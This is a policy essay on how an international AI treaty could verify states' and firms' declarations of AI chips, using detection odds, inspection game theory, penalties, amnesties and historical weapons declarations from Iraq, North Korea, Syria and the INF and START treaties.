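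The threshold of 10,000 H100e rests on one 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say this shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have methods that don't appear in open research.

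Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues at MIRI are more optimistic about finding sites of 10,000 chips. The two groups disagree mainly about states that try hard to hide a site, the case with the least public evidence.

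How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement bans. The MIRI draft limits training to 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set looser limits of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming half utilisation.

| Training limit (operations) | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
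| 10²⁴ | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 117 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

Suppose monitors have a 50% chance each year of finding a hidden site of 10,000 H100e. The site would have to run for 3.2 years to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give monitors an 89% chance of finding it. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, which would give them a chance of about 0.2%. The real odds would be higher, because the owner would also have to keep the site secret while preparing the run. But under the stricter limit, monitors might well not find the site until the banned run had finished.

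### People who know

Large secrets are hard to keep partly because many people have to know them. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, use this to explain why employers and workers seldom conspire to hide wages. In a big firm, many people see the true accounts, and any one of them could expose the fraud. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI chips. If an illegal operation needed technicians at a great many sites, its organisers could never be sure that none of them would report it.

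MIRI doesn't estimate how likely any one person is to report a false declaration, and the chance that somebody does is very sensitive to that number. Suppose 200 people know that a site is missing from the register and decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If each has a 0.01% chance, that falls to 2%.

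An insider can also supply evidence that satellites and invoices cannot, such as who ordered a hall removed from the declaration. This would help distinguish a lie from an oversight, which is otherwise hard for smaller sites.

Insiders are likely to be more willing to speak in some countries than in others. An American who works for a private cloud company can find a lawyer or a newspaper fairly easily. If the company has also misled its investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission may pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects in a large case. In China, passing state secrets abroad can bring life imprisonment, and in 2017 the Beijing authorities offered up to 500,000 yuan for tips about foreign spies.

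But workers who leak from classified sites in democracies also take serious risks. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, faces espionage charges in the United States and lives in Russia. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described its work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Both men were abroad when they went public. The MIRI agreement offers whistleblowers incentives and safe harbour, but a promise of protection does little for technicians who cannot leave the country or whose families would have to stay behind.

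A lack of insider reports is weaker evidence of honesty in a closed country than in an open one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a large undeclared site. In an open country, where an insider would have a 50% chance of exposing such a site within a year, a year without a report should reduce the rival's estimate to about 5%. In a country where the chance of exposure is only 5%, the estimate should fall only to 9.5%. The more closed state would have to accept more inspections to earn the same trust.

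### Visits to suspected sites

A tip or a satellite image usually raises a suspicion that only a visit can confirm or rule out. Routine inspections cover only registered sites, so they can't find undeclared ones. Challenge inspections can, because another party may request a visit to any suspected site, declared or not. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could inspect sites they suspected and carry out random inspections.

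Suppose a country has 500 undeclared buildings that could contain a large number of AI chips, and inspectors can visit 50 of them a year. If they choose at random, a building that does contain them has a 10% chance of being visited each year. If tips and electricity records narrow the list to 100 buildings, including that one, the chance rises to 50%. Evidence too weak to prove a violation by itself can therefore still help inspectors choose where to go.

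A visit that finds nothing clears only the building inspected, and only for that day. A state may also turn inspectors away to protect other secrets, as Iraq did in the 1990s, so a refusal doesn't settle whether it is hiding chips. And a government that demands many visits and finds nothing will struggle politically to justify more.

### One hidden site or ten

A state that hides chips at several sites risks discovery at each one. If each site has a 10% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that monitors find at least one of ten sites is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With fifty sites, it is over 99%. Smaller sites are harder to spot, but a state needs more of them to hold the same number of chips.

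The chances are probably not fully independent, however, because the same security service might guard all ten sites and the same officials might know about them. Suppose the service is equally likely to be good or bad at its job. If it is good, each site has a 2% chance of discovery, and if it is bad, each has an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance of finding at least one of the ten falls from 65% to 52%. If the sites are so closely linked that monitors find either all of them or none, that chance is only 10%.

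| Hidden sites | Chance of finding at least one if independent | If partly linked | If fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 82% | 10% |

On average, monitors find a tenth of the hidden sites in all three cases. Links between sites make it more likely that the state escapes detection entirely, but they also make a discovery more damaging. An official who defects with the full list exposes every site at once, whereas an inspection that happens to find an independent site exposes only that site.

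Detection methods can also fail together. Suppose that, for one hidden site, sales records have a 40% chance of exposing it, satellite images 30%, insiders 20% and challenge inspections 10%. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. A private firm would face something like those odds, because it doesn't control its supplier or the inspectors, and its staff can report it to the government.

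A government might be able to control both the sales records and the staff, leaving only satellites and inspections, which together would have a 37% chance of catching a false declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites need no cooperation from the country they are watching, whereas electricity records need help from its power companies. A rival could improve its odds by getting sales records from foreign suppliers, which the government does not control, but this option largely disappears if the state makes its own chips.

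## When do penalties and rewards make the truth the better choice?

A private firm might face a 70% chance of being exposed for hiding one site, while a government that controls its chip makers and technicians might face a 37% chance. Whether either chance is high enough to deter lying depends on what the declarer gains from the lie and what it would lose if exposed.

### The truth threshold

Call the gain from hiding chips *B* and the loss on exposure *L*, both measured against having told the truth. If the chance of exposure is *p*, a lie brings (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L* on average. Honesty pays better when that sum is below zero, which means when

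*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for a state under an arms control treaty. In an invented example, a cloud company would gain $200 million by hiding a site. If exposure would cost it $1 billion, it does better to tell the truth once the chance of exposure passes 17%. If exposure would cost it only $20 million, that chance has to pass 91%.

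The same formula gives the loss that a declarer must expect at a given chance of exposure.

| Chance of exposure | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain | Loss needed if the gain is $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | $86 million |
| 37% | 1.7 | $341 million |
| 10% | 9 | $1.8 billion |
| 1% | 99 | $19.8 billion |

*L* has to be the net loss. A firm that pays a $1 billion fine but keeps the $200 million it made is only $800 million worse off than if it had been honest, so its threshold is 20%. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of US export rules. BIS estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales. A company that foresaw that penalty would still have expected to gain by breaking the rules if it thought the chance of exposure was well below 50%.

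Analysts can often estimate gains and losses such as *B* and *L* only very roughly, or not at all, according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). It helps that only the ratio of the two matters. The formula also ignores the ordinary tendency to obey the law. Inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on data verification.

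### Why inspectors can't deter every lie

So far the chance of exposure has been fixed, but inspectors choose how often to look, and a declarer considers this when deciding whether to lie. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The study of these games grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and pollution control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

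Avenhaus explains the game with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Buying a ticket is worthwhile for passengers if the chance of a check is greater than the fare divided by the fine. Checks are worthwhile for the company if the share of fare dodgers is greater than the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €2, a fine of €40 and a cost of €1 per check, inspectors end up checking 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers don't pay. Neither number can fall to zero, because if everybody paid, checks would bring in no fines, the company would stop them, and some passengers would then stop paying.

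A treaty body doesn't live on fines, but a similar problem arises if its inspections sometimes produce false alarms, which embarrass it and anger an honest state. Let *V* be how much better off the body is when it catches a violation than when it misses one, *e* the cost to it of a false alarm, *D* the chance that an inspection exposes a real violation and α the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest state. In Avenhaus's model the inspected state then cheats with probability *q*, where

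1/*q* = 1 + (*V*/*e*) × (*D*/α).

When *V* is 20 times *e* and inspections expose half of violations, the state cheats about 1% of the time if one inspection in ten raises a false alarm, and nearly 4% of the time if four in ten do.

The penalty for cheating doesn't appear in that formula. A harsher penalty lets the inspectors inspect less often, and in the model they do so until cheating is as attractive as before. So harsher penalties would not make declarations more honest if the treaty body responded by inspecting less.

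False alarms also make honesty less attractive. Suppose a false accusation would cost an honest firm $500 million and happens in a fifth of inspections, so even a truthful firm expects to lose $100 million. With *B* at $200 million and *L* at $1 billion, the chance of exposure needed to keep the firm honest then rises from 17% to 25%.

### What announcing the inspection rate changes

Inspectors do better if they announce their plan first and can't go back on it. In Avenhaus's version, the treaty body always inspects and announces how readily it will raise an alarm. It makes the alarm just sensitive enough that the state gains nothing by lying, and the state then complies. The loop in the Munich example disappears because the inspectors have given up the option of not inspecting.

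*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this to inspectors with a limited number of visits. They commit to a "roulette wheel", a random draw whose odds the other side can check. Suppose they have one visit a year, which can fall in any quarter, and the declarer would lose five times as much if caught as it would gain from one lie. Under von Stengel's formula, the visit has a one in nine chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a two in three chance of falling in the last. At those odds, the declarer gains no more on average by lying before the visit than by waiting to lie until after it, so it stays honest until the inspectors have come.

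After the visit, the declarer can lie safely for the rest of the year. The inspectors have a one in three chance of coming early enough to leave such a gap. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections, with a public random draw, instead of a fixed number. The declarer could then never be sure that the last visit was over.

A promise to continue inspections is hard to keep. When everyone has been honest for five years, a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for inspections, but cutting them brings back the incentive to lie. The treaty could fix the inspection budget for a decade, or let the rival state carry out the inspections, since it has its own reasons to keep checking.

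More frequent visits also reduce the penalty a treaty needs. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that a cheater's gain grows with every month it goes undetected, and that a full year-end stocktake always exposes the cheating. Suppose hidden chips earn their owner $100 million a quarter, which it keeps even if caught. The table shows the penalty needed to make honesty the better choice if inspectors could make up to three surprise visits, at the ends of the first three quarters.

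| Surprise visits a year | Penalty needed if every visit exposes the lie | Penalty needed if half of visits do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | $400 million |
| 1 | $183 million | $267 million |
| 2 | $133 million | $200 million |
| 3 | $100 million | $188 million |

The first visit is by far the most useful. But the annual stocktake is a realistic assumption only for sites on the register, where inspectors can count every rack. Inspectors may never reach a site that the owner left off.

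Inspecting all states at the same rate would also deter some and not others, because a state with more to gain from cheating needs a higher chance of exposure to be deterred. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA officials nevertheless wanted one technical standard for everybody. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that they were seeking "a technical solution of a political problem". A chip treaty would face the same awkward choice, because inspecting China ten times as often as Portugal would publicly show that inspectors suspected China more.

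### Fines and the people who sign

US export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. If a country applied the same rule to false chip declarations, Tern Compute would risk a fine of up to $94 million for leaving out its 1,500 chips, which cost $47 million. If hiding them gained the company $30 million, the maximum fine would outweigh that gain only if the chance of exposure were above about 32%. The European Union's AI Act ties the fine to the size of the company instead. A firm that gives the authorities incorrect or misleading information can owe up to 1% of its worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $400 billion in sales, the maximum is $4 billion, so a lie worth $200 million would lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above 5%.

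A fine deters a firm less if the firm thinks a court might cancel it, and WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority for the November 2026 rule suggest that some firms will think so. A company that thought there was a 40% chance the courts would strike down a reporting rule would count a $1 billion loss as $600 million, and its threshold would rise from 17% to 25%. A fine also depends on the government wanting to collect it, and a government that had asked a company to hide chips would be unlikely to punish the company for doing so.

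Personal liability changes the calculation because the executive who signs the declaration doesn't receive the firm's $200 million. The firm can reimburse her for a fine, but she would have to serve a prison sentence herself. If a false signature would bring her a bonus of $1 million, and she would pay $20 million to stay out of prison, she should refuse to sign once the chance of exposure passes 5%.

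Since 2002 American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and they face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first to be tried under that provision. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy said he had known nothing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A law on chip declarations would therefore have to make signatories liable for failing to do specified checks, such as matching invoices to racks, as well as for lying.

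Rewards for informers raise the chance of exposure, which can be cheaper than raising the penalty. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a memo to the US Commerce Department, recommends paying people who report chip smuggling and protecting their identity. If a reward raised each insider's yearly chance of reporting a site from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 200 insiders reported it in a given year would rise from 2% to 18%. That would be just enough to deter the company with $200 million to gain and $1 billion to lose.

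### Owning up late

Some owners will discover, months after filing, that they left chips out. Whether they admit it depends on how much confessing reduces the penalty they would face if exposed. If confessing halves the penalty, it is the better choice only for owners who think the chance of exposure is above 50%. Cutting the penalty to a tenth makes confessing the better choice for anyone who puts that chance above 10%.

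BIS's penalty guidelines are close to the first case. In serious cases a voluntary disclosure roughly halves the maximum penalty, and since 2023 the agency has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. A treaty body that expected many honest mistakes in the first register would want to be more generous in the first year or two, and stricter afterwards. The discount for disclosure would have to end once inspectors had asked about a site, because otherwise an owner could hide chips for years and confess only when inspectors arrived.

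### Amnesty for chips of doubtful origin

A reduced penalty is not enough to make the truth the better choice for owners whose whole stock is evidence of an offence. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled into China, worth about $20 billion at 2025 prices. Operators who rented chips to Chinese firms face the same problem, because BIS now treats those rentals as illegal, according to National Law Review. Declaring even openly purchased chips can be risky. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A firm outside China that truthfully listed its Ascend chips on a register open to the US government would be giving it evidence of a possible violation.

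An amnesty would remove that reason for silence, but it would also reward smugglers and might encourage new ones. Suppose a dealer would make $50 million from a shipment if he got away with it and lose $200 million if caught, and he thinks there is a 30% chance of being caught. He would lose $25 million on average, so he doesn't ship the chips. If he believes there is a 50% chance that an amnesty will cancel the penalty and let him keep the money, he expects to gain $12.5 million, so he ships them.

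The American tax authorities dealt with a similar problem between 2009 and 2018, when they let people with secret foreign bank accounts come forward, usually without prosecution. About 56,000 did so and paid a total of $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. The penalty began at 20% of the highest balance in the account and later rose to 27.5%, or 50% for customers of certain banks, so waiting for a better offer meant a higher penalty. The programme opened weeks after the Swiss bank UBS had agreed to identify some of its American customers, which made exposure look much more likely.

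An amnesty for chips could copy both features. It could cover only chips delivered before a cutoff date that had already passed when the amnesty was announced, charge a fee that rose each quarter, and start when chip makers handed over their sales records. It could also cover owners but not dealers. Forgiving owners would give up little, since American prosecutors can seldom reach a company in Shenzhen anyway, but an owner who wanted more chips from his dealer might still stay silent to protect him. On balance, an amnesty seems justified for a first register if the alternative is to begin with perhaps a third of China's computing capacity missing, though a second amnesty would be much harder to defend.

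### Chips only for those who declare

Governments that control the supply of chips can require a truthful declaration from anyone who wants to buy more. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest in this direction. It put most countries in a middle tier with a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. A specially certified company from one of these countries could have more than six times its country's cap, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The rule required certified companies to report to BIS, and required those in the most favoured class to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. The United States never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026,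 so nobody knows whether certified companies would have reported truthfully.

Conditional supply, unlike a fine, requires no proof in court, because the seller can stop shipping. The loss is also largest for the firms that matter most, which are those expanding fast. If a firm buys 20,000 chips a year and would earn $10,000 on each, a three-year cut-off costs it $600 million. If the firm also loses the gain from lying when it is exposed, that would deter a lie worth $200 million at any chance of exposure above 25%.

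In a smaller version, the chip maker could collect a deposit of, say, 5% of the purchase price and return it in five yearly instalments to whoever declares the chip. On 1,500 H100s that is about $2.3 million, too little to outweigh a profitable lie, though it might well pay for the paperwork that makes small owners declare late. Authorities could also use unclaimed deposits to see which chips had gone missing. The scheme would need the cooperation of only a few manufacturers.

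Cutting off supply threatens a state much less if it has its own chip industry. The state loses only the advantage of foreign chips over the domestic ones that replace them, and that advantage shrinks as its factories improve. Huawei already supplies more computing power in China than Nvidia does. In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, a chip that Washington had just allowed them to buy again, which suggests that Beijing valued access less than its own firms did. Conditional supply may therefore influence Chinese companies at the margin, but it is unlikely to decide what their government declares. It would have more influence over Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf states, which buy nearly all their AI chips from American designers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Washington has threatened import restrictions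 against countries that tolerate evasion.

Cloud services could be a reward in the same way. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting states to their proposed treaty with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with 3,000 chips might declare them all in return for time on 30,000.

### Who punishes a liar without a court?

Losing its reputation can cost a firm more than any fine. The economists Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American firms that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar of inflated market value, a firm lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. The economists attributed 36 cents of the extra loss to fines and lawsuits and $2.71 to lost reputation, which raises a firm's costs because lenders, suppliers and customers no longer take its word.

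But those firms had deceived the people they did business with. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that firms that had broken environmental laws lost only about as much in share value as they paid in legal penalties. The victims were neighbours, whose trust the firms didn't need. A chip owner that lies to a treaty body is more like those polluters. Its customers may not mind that it hid 5,000 chips, and some might prefer a provider that governments know little about.

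A firm would suffer commercially for a false declaration if its exposure also revealed a lie to an important business partner, such as a lender. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions of dollars against their chips, and a lender with a claim on 10,000 H100s wants to know where they are. If Tern told its bank that it had 10,000 and the treaty body that it had 8,500, and this came out, the bank would ask which figure was false and might call in the loan. Governments could strengthen this effect by barring firms that make false declarations from public contracts, or by requiring listed companies to give investors and inspectors the same figures.

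A state has no shareholders, but its honesty affects its later agreements. Fearon argues that repeated dealings can make announcements informative, and this applies to states provided the government expects to need its rivals' trust in ten years. A leader who expects one technology to decide the contest before then would care little about his reputation.

### What can a rival credibly threaten?

In a treaty between rivals, the main penalty for lying is that the other side stops complying too. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their AI work if they can't trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only around six months. A state that lied would therefore have to weigh its hidden gains against renewed competition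 from a rival not far behind.

A threat to end the treaty over a small omission is hard to believe. Suppose the United States values a treaty with China at 100, and discovering 1,000 undeclared chips reduces that value to 98. If it ended the treaty, it would give up the remaining 98 to punish a loss of 2. Chinese officials can work this out, and could leave out another 1,000 chips the following year. Actual behaviour fits this reasoning fairly well. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but stayed in it until 2019.

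The threat becomes believable if a small omission changes what the rival thinks about the rest of the declaration. If inspectors find 1,000 chips in a guarded building, with altered serial numbers and staff who have rehearsed their answers, Washington may conclude that there are another 100,000 elsewhere, and the treaty may then do it more harm than good. A state that wanted to keep the treaty would therefore have reason to confess small omissions quickly.

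Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. The law of treaties lets a state suspend part of an agreement after a material breach by the other side, so the United States could keep the treaty and remove from monitoring as many of its own chips as the other side had hidden. But a matching response sets *L* equal to *B*, which puts the threshold at 50%, so a government with a 37% chance of exposure would still lie. A response that made *L* three times *B* would lower the threshold to 25%, which would be enough. It might combine extra inspections, a cut in the offender's permitted chips and the loss of shared services.

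Someone must also be able to impose the penalty. The vetoes in the MIRI draft would let the United States and China each block any collective penalty against itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided that problem by making United Nations sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and they returned in September 2025. Baker and colleagues have the opposite worry, that monitoring equipment able to disable chips could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That would protect states, but the lying state might be one of the parties whose approval is needed. The quickest penalties are those a state can impose alone, such as tariffs, export bans and acquiring more chips itself.

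### When no penalty is large enough

The truth threshold can't realistically be met if a state places an extremely high value on a secret lead in AI. If its leaders believed that lead was worth $10 trillion, and the chance of exposure was 37%, the penalty would have to be about $17 trillion, close to China's annual economic output. No rival could impose that short of war, and a threat of war over a chip count would be even less credible than a threat to end the treaty.

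The loss from being caught may also shrink as the gain from cheating grows. A government that completed its project might become strong enough to ignore sanctions, so they would deter it only if it expected to be caught before then. *Timely inspection and deterrence* deals with such agreements, in which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time. A large hidden site could break a limit as strict as the MIRI draft's in about a day, so inspectors would have to find the site before anyone used it.

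How large *B* looks also depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A leader who shared Scher and colleagues' fear of human extinction would see no benefit in hiding chips to build superintelligence. One who put the risk at 10% and expected a very large benefit might do it, and the treaty would also have to deter him.

If penalties can't be made large enough, the alternative is to reduce the gain from lying. One way is to let each side keep trained staff and chips in monitored storage, so that it can resume quickly and a cheat who is caught keeps his lead for months rather than permanently. A less strict limit would also help. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s is about 0.05% of the world's total and hardly matters while everyone is racing, but it might be the most dangerous cluster in the world if everyone else has stopped. The strictest treaties therefore reward false declarations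 the most, and they need the most evidence from sources that the declaring state doesn't control.

A state that hides chips gains some protection against a rival that may be hiding them too. A government that thinks its rival is probably lying will risk heavy penalties for that protection. When inspectors confirm the rival's figures, the protection is worth less, so a penalty that was too small to deter hiding in the first year of a treaty might be large enough in the fifth.

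## How truthful have states' past declarations of weapons been?

No state has had to declare its AI chips to a rival, but many have had to declare plutonium, poison gas, missiles or tanks. Some of those declarations held up for decades, while others left out whole factories. In several cases, inspectors learned what was missing only after the government that made the declaration had lost a war or fallen.

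### Plutonium and uranium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising never to build nuclear weapons, but did not accept full inspections by the IAEA until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's working figure for one bomb is 8 kilograms.

Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant with cloths, and laboratories worked out how long ago the plutonium in the collected particles had been separated. Reactor plutonium includes plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium every 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so *t* years later the ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1. In 1992, the ratio would have been about 5% for plutonium separated in 1991, 10% for 1990, and 16% for 1989. The samples indicated separation in all three years,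 so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared.

The false declaration went unchallenged for only a few months. The IAEA asked to visit two sites it suspected held waste from the undeclared operations. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. Exposure did it very little harm. Under a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium plants, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

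Iraq hid its nuclear weapons work for much longer. It had declared its research reactors and their fuel, and IAEA inspectors visited them regularly and found nothing wrong. From the early 1980s, Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites. Some of this work took place in buildings next to the declared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

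The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let in inspectors with much wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, but withheld more information until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and the government, afraid of what he would reveal, handed over a large store of documents.

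Those lies kept harming Iraq after it stopped telling them. The Security Council made the lifting of sanctions depend on disarmament, and most sanctions lasted until 2003. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying that it had no banned weapons. The United States called it false and invaded three months later, but American search teams found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons in 1991, often in secret and without proper records, so it could not prove its claim, which was largely true.

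South Africa is the best example of an honest nuclear declaration. It built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. The inventory was not required to mention the bombs and did not. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in March 1993.

Inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had not kept enough uranium for a seventh bomb. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium it should have produced, then compared the result with the inventory. The figures did not match at first, which could have meant hidden material or badly measured waste, but further work pointed to the waste. The agency reported in 1993 that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete, but it did not conclude until about 2010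 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. Declaring truthfully placed little burden on South Africa beyond years of access and paperwork.

A state can fail to account for all its weapons material even when it isn't trying to deceive anyone. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of the 111 tonnes of plutonium that the country had made or acquired since the 1940s. About 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5%, was missing from the inventory. Most of the shortfall was probably due to poor measurement and plutonium stuck in pipes and waste, but it would be enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each.

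### Poison gas in Libya and Syria

Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. In March 2004 it declared about 23 tonnes of mustard agent, roughly 1,300 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons, and more than 3,500 empty bombs. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year. In late 2011, after rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, the new authorities reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, along with a few bombs, that his government had not declared. Inspectors confirmed this in January 2012.

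The hidden shells contained only a small fraction of the declared amount of agent, but they were the part of the arsenal ready to fire. The omission lasted more than seven years and had no consequences for Gaddafi's government, because nobody found out while it was in power. An army that could count thousands of empty bombs should have known about its loaded shells, though a clerical mistake is possible.

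Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. According to the Middle East blog Al-Bab (2025), Syria's first declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites, and the government later acknowledged that this declaration was incomplete.

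Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, began finding contradictions in Syria's declaration in 2014. Over the following years they recorded 26 issues and resolved seven. In 2020 the organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not, and in 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never used before. They were also punishing Syria for using sarin and chlorine, so only part of this penalty was for the false declaration.

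For a decade, inspectors were fairly sure that Syria's declaration was false but couldn't say where the missing weapons were. That changed after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported that Syria had declared 26 locations and that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. In May 2026, more than twelve years after the declaration, a team visiting some of the undeclared sites found dozens of bombs and rockets. They include the type of rocket that hit Ghouta in 2013 and the type of bomb dropped on two towns in 2017, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

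The inspectors had doubted the declaration for years before the new government took over, and in May they found the weapons themselves. The evidence therefore doesn't rest only on the new government, which had an interest in exposing its predecessor. Russia, Assad's ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*.

Syria's foreign minister said that in June 2026 the country added a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions to its declaration (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria regained its rights in July. The corrected declaration may still be incomplete, because inspectors identified more equipment in early November, probably for making or using chemical weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The foreign minister blames land mines and lost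 records for the slow progress. Earlier, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could secure them, so even a cooperative government may not know what it holds.

Assad's nuclear declarations were false too. The IAEA found in 2026 that his government had failed to report nuclear material, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). It had concluded years earlier that a building Israel bombed in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor. In evidence Baker quotes from that investigation, Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Sellers' records could contradict a false chip declaration in the same way.

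### Missiles and tanks

The United States and the Soviet Union made largely accurate declarations of their nuclear missiles, although they had more reason than most states to lie to each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors checked the lists on site. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

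For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left through its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Neither team could enter the plant, and both examined only vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile.

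START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, required both sides to declare the number, type and location of their missiles and bombers and to keep the data up to date. Baker explains that declaring locations makes a lie easier to catch. If a country declares only a national total of 300 missiles, a rival would have to visit every base to disprove it, but if the country lists the missiles at each of ten bases, a visit to any one of them could expose a lie. START and its successor, New START, allowed a fixed number of inspections a year. The two countries carried out 328 under New START before the pandemic halted them in 2020.

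The INF lists had a gap. In 1990, after its communist leadership fell, East Germany revealed that it had some SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union was supposed to have eliminated. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them as well. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before signing the treaty, and the United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith. In 2014 the United States made a much more serious accusation against Russia, over a banned cruise missile. Officials later dated the first tests to 2008, which would mean the violation went at least six years without a public accusation.

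A state can also make its declaration look better without writing anything false. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, including about 16,000 tanks, east of the Urals, where the treaty did not require it to declare or destroy them. The Soviet Union also assigned three army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that their weapons did not count under the treaty.

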